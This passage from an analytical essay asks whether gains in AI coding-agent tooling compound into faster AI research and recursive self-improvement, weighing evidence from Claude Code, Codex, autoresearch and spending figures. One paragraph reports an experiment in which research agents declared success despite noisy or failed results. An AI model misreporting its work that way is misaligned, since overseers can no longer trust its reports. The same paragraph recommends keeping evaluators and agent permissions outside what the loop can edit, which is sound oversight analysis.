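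Ding considers two other objections, that growing complexity offsets the gains and that a large team dilutes them, and replies that both confirm that code isn't the bottleneck. That is a fair description of the present, but the bottleneck could move. Cherny says Claude already finds feature ideas in bug reports and on social media, and often has finished changes waiting in the morning, but doesn't say how many of those changes are worth keeping.

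Ding's argument counts against feedback so strong that a few months' head start gives an unbeatable lead, but it can't distinguish weak compounding from none. Cherny advises customers to give Claude Code to one team but not another, and compare their speed, security and polish. To test for compounding, a company could instead give both teams the same model and let only one keep improving its tooling. If the gains compound, the difference in the teams' speed should keep growing for a year or more.

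### Lessons that carry over

The bottleneck shifts in both developer tooling and AI research. Cherny says that on Claude Code it moved from writing code to reviewing it, and then to maintainability and security. Anthropic as a whole now has far more ideas, tools and projects than it can pursue, so choosing among them matters more. Claude isn't yet a reliable substitute for people in making those choices. In the test where Claude Mythos Preview beat researchers who were about to take a wrong turn, Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already good. In those cases, an AI judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

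Reliable checks also matter in both developer tooling and AI research, and developers can easily study them in tooling. Cherny says that a team of Claude reviewers catches "pretty much every bug". Anthropic's analysis of past failures on its website found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. The figures may describe different versions of the reviewer, and the bugs in the analysis were harder to catch than average because they had already escaped human reviewers. But those are also the bugs that matter most if agents take over review. The problem is worse in research. Weng recounts an experiment by Trehan and Chopra in which agents that tried to turn ideas into papers declared success despite noisy or failed results. Weng recommends keeping the evaluator and the agents' permissions outside what the loop can edit.

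Upkeep also grows as agents produce more. Orosz reports that the founder of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, warned his team that agents discourage them from tidying up code and don't make the team faster. An AI company must also maintain training code, data and benchmarks, and mistakes in them can waste experiments. In the paper-writing experiment, agents lost important details on long projects unless they saved their logs to files, much as coding agents lose lessons that nobody stores. leehanchung (2026) asks in *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* which parts of a harness are still needed as models improve, and the same question applies to research tooling.

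### What a developer's loop can't measure

Even a perfect measurement of r for tooling would tell a developer almost nothing about r for frontier research, because developers look for better instructions and scripts while researchers look for better ways to train models, and these two supplies of ideas may run out at different rates. The effect of automating research is also very uncertain. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, automated researchers might raise the yearly gain in efficiency by only 20 per cent, double it, or, in an extreme case, raise it in proportion to their number.

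As a model of AI research, developer tooling also understates how much compute experiments can require. A test suite that takes a minute can run hundreds of times a day on one computer, so more agents can run more tests. Testing a training method at scale may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, which lets agents run small training experiments, falls between the two. Phil Schmid reports in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that it ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that carried over. Together, these changes cut the time to train a small model by 11 per cent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. At frontier scale, running 700 experiments to find 20 useful changes could be unaffordable.

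If a developer's tooling gains level off, that is therefore weak evidence against acceleration in an AI company's feedback loop. With a fixed model, we should expect tooling gains to level off whether or not automated research would accelerate. Suppose someone thinks acceleration is as likely as not, and expects developers' gains to level off in 90 per cent of cases where research would accelerate and 95 per cent of cases where it wouldn't. Seeing the gains level off should lower their estimate only from 50 to 49 per cent.

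Large gains for developers are weak evidence for acceleration, because they usually have other explanations. A new model may have come from outside the developer's tooling loop, or the developer may have made a valuable improvement that can happen only once. If large gains would appear in 80 per cent of cases with acceleration and 70 per cent without, they should raise a 50 per cent estimate of acceleration to just 53 per cent. Gains that kept growing for a long time while the model and the developer's effort stayed the same would be much stronger evidence, since AI companies could run the same loop and improve their models too. Even then, a shortage of compute for experiments could limit the companies' larger loop.

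### Where the loops join

Inside AI companies, the tooling loop is part of the research loop. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* that the Codex team used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the problem to a single debugging setting in about two hours. An engineer would normally have needed two to three days. Hyperdimensional argues that much AI research is engineering of this kind, a long search for small gains in efficiency.

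Such examples show that tooling speeds up research, but not by how much. According to Schmid, Google's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best, made one piece of Gemini's training code 23 per cent faster. If that piece took 5 per cent of training time, the whole run would be about 1 per cent shorter.

Spending on agents gives a rough idea of the link's size. Willison reproduces a chart from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, which shows the median researcher's coding-agent use rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 a day in June and $600 a day in late August. At 250 working days a year, $600 a day is $150,000. Assuming pay and experiment compute cost another $1 million per researcher, a made-up but conservative figure, agents would account for 13 per cent of the research budget. In the favourable version of Cunningham and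 colleagues' estimate, a company would have to spend about half its budget on AI researchers for the loop to sustain itself.

The calculation may leave out agents that work without a particular researcher, and heavy users could make the average much higher than the median. Spending is also rising quickly, and if it quadrupled again while other costs stayed the same, the share would reach 38 per cent. Willison guesses that the jump after July came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra, so better models seem to be strengthening this link.

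Developers outside the companies contribute revenue. Huxiu puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at about $2.5 billion in February and more than $14 billion in June, roughly a fifth of Anthropic's total of about $65 billion at the end of July. The June rate works out to $3.5 billion a quarter, about a third of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter. Some of that revenue has to pay for running Claude Code. The rest can buy chips for research, though a software-only explosion by definition happens without additional chips.

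Developers' sessions could also supply training data, because they record which attempts passed the tests and which ones a person had to correct. Schmid describes a method that edits a harness partly to make the records of an agent's work better training data for future models. No public figures seem to exist on how much AI companies gain from such data. Weng expects models to eventually absorb many harness improvements, as they did with earlier prompting tricks. If so, some of today's tooling will help train models that no longer need it. Weng still expects people to have to supply goals and context.
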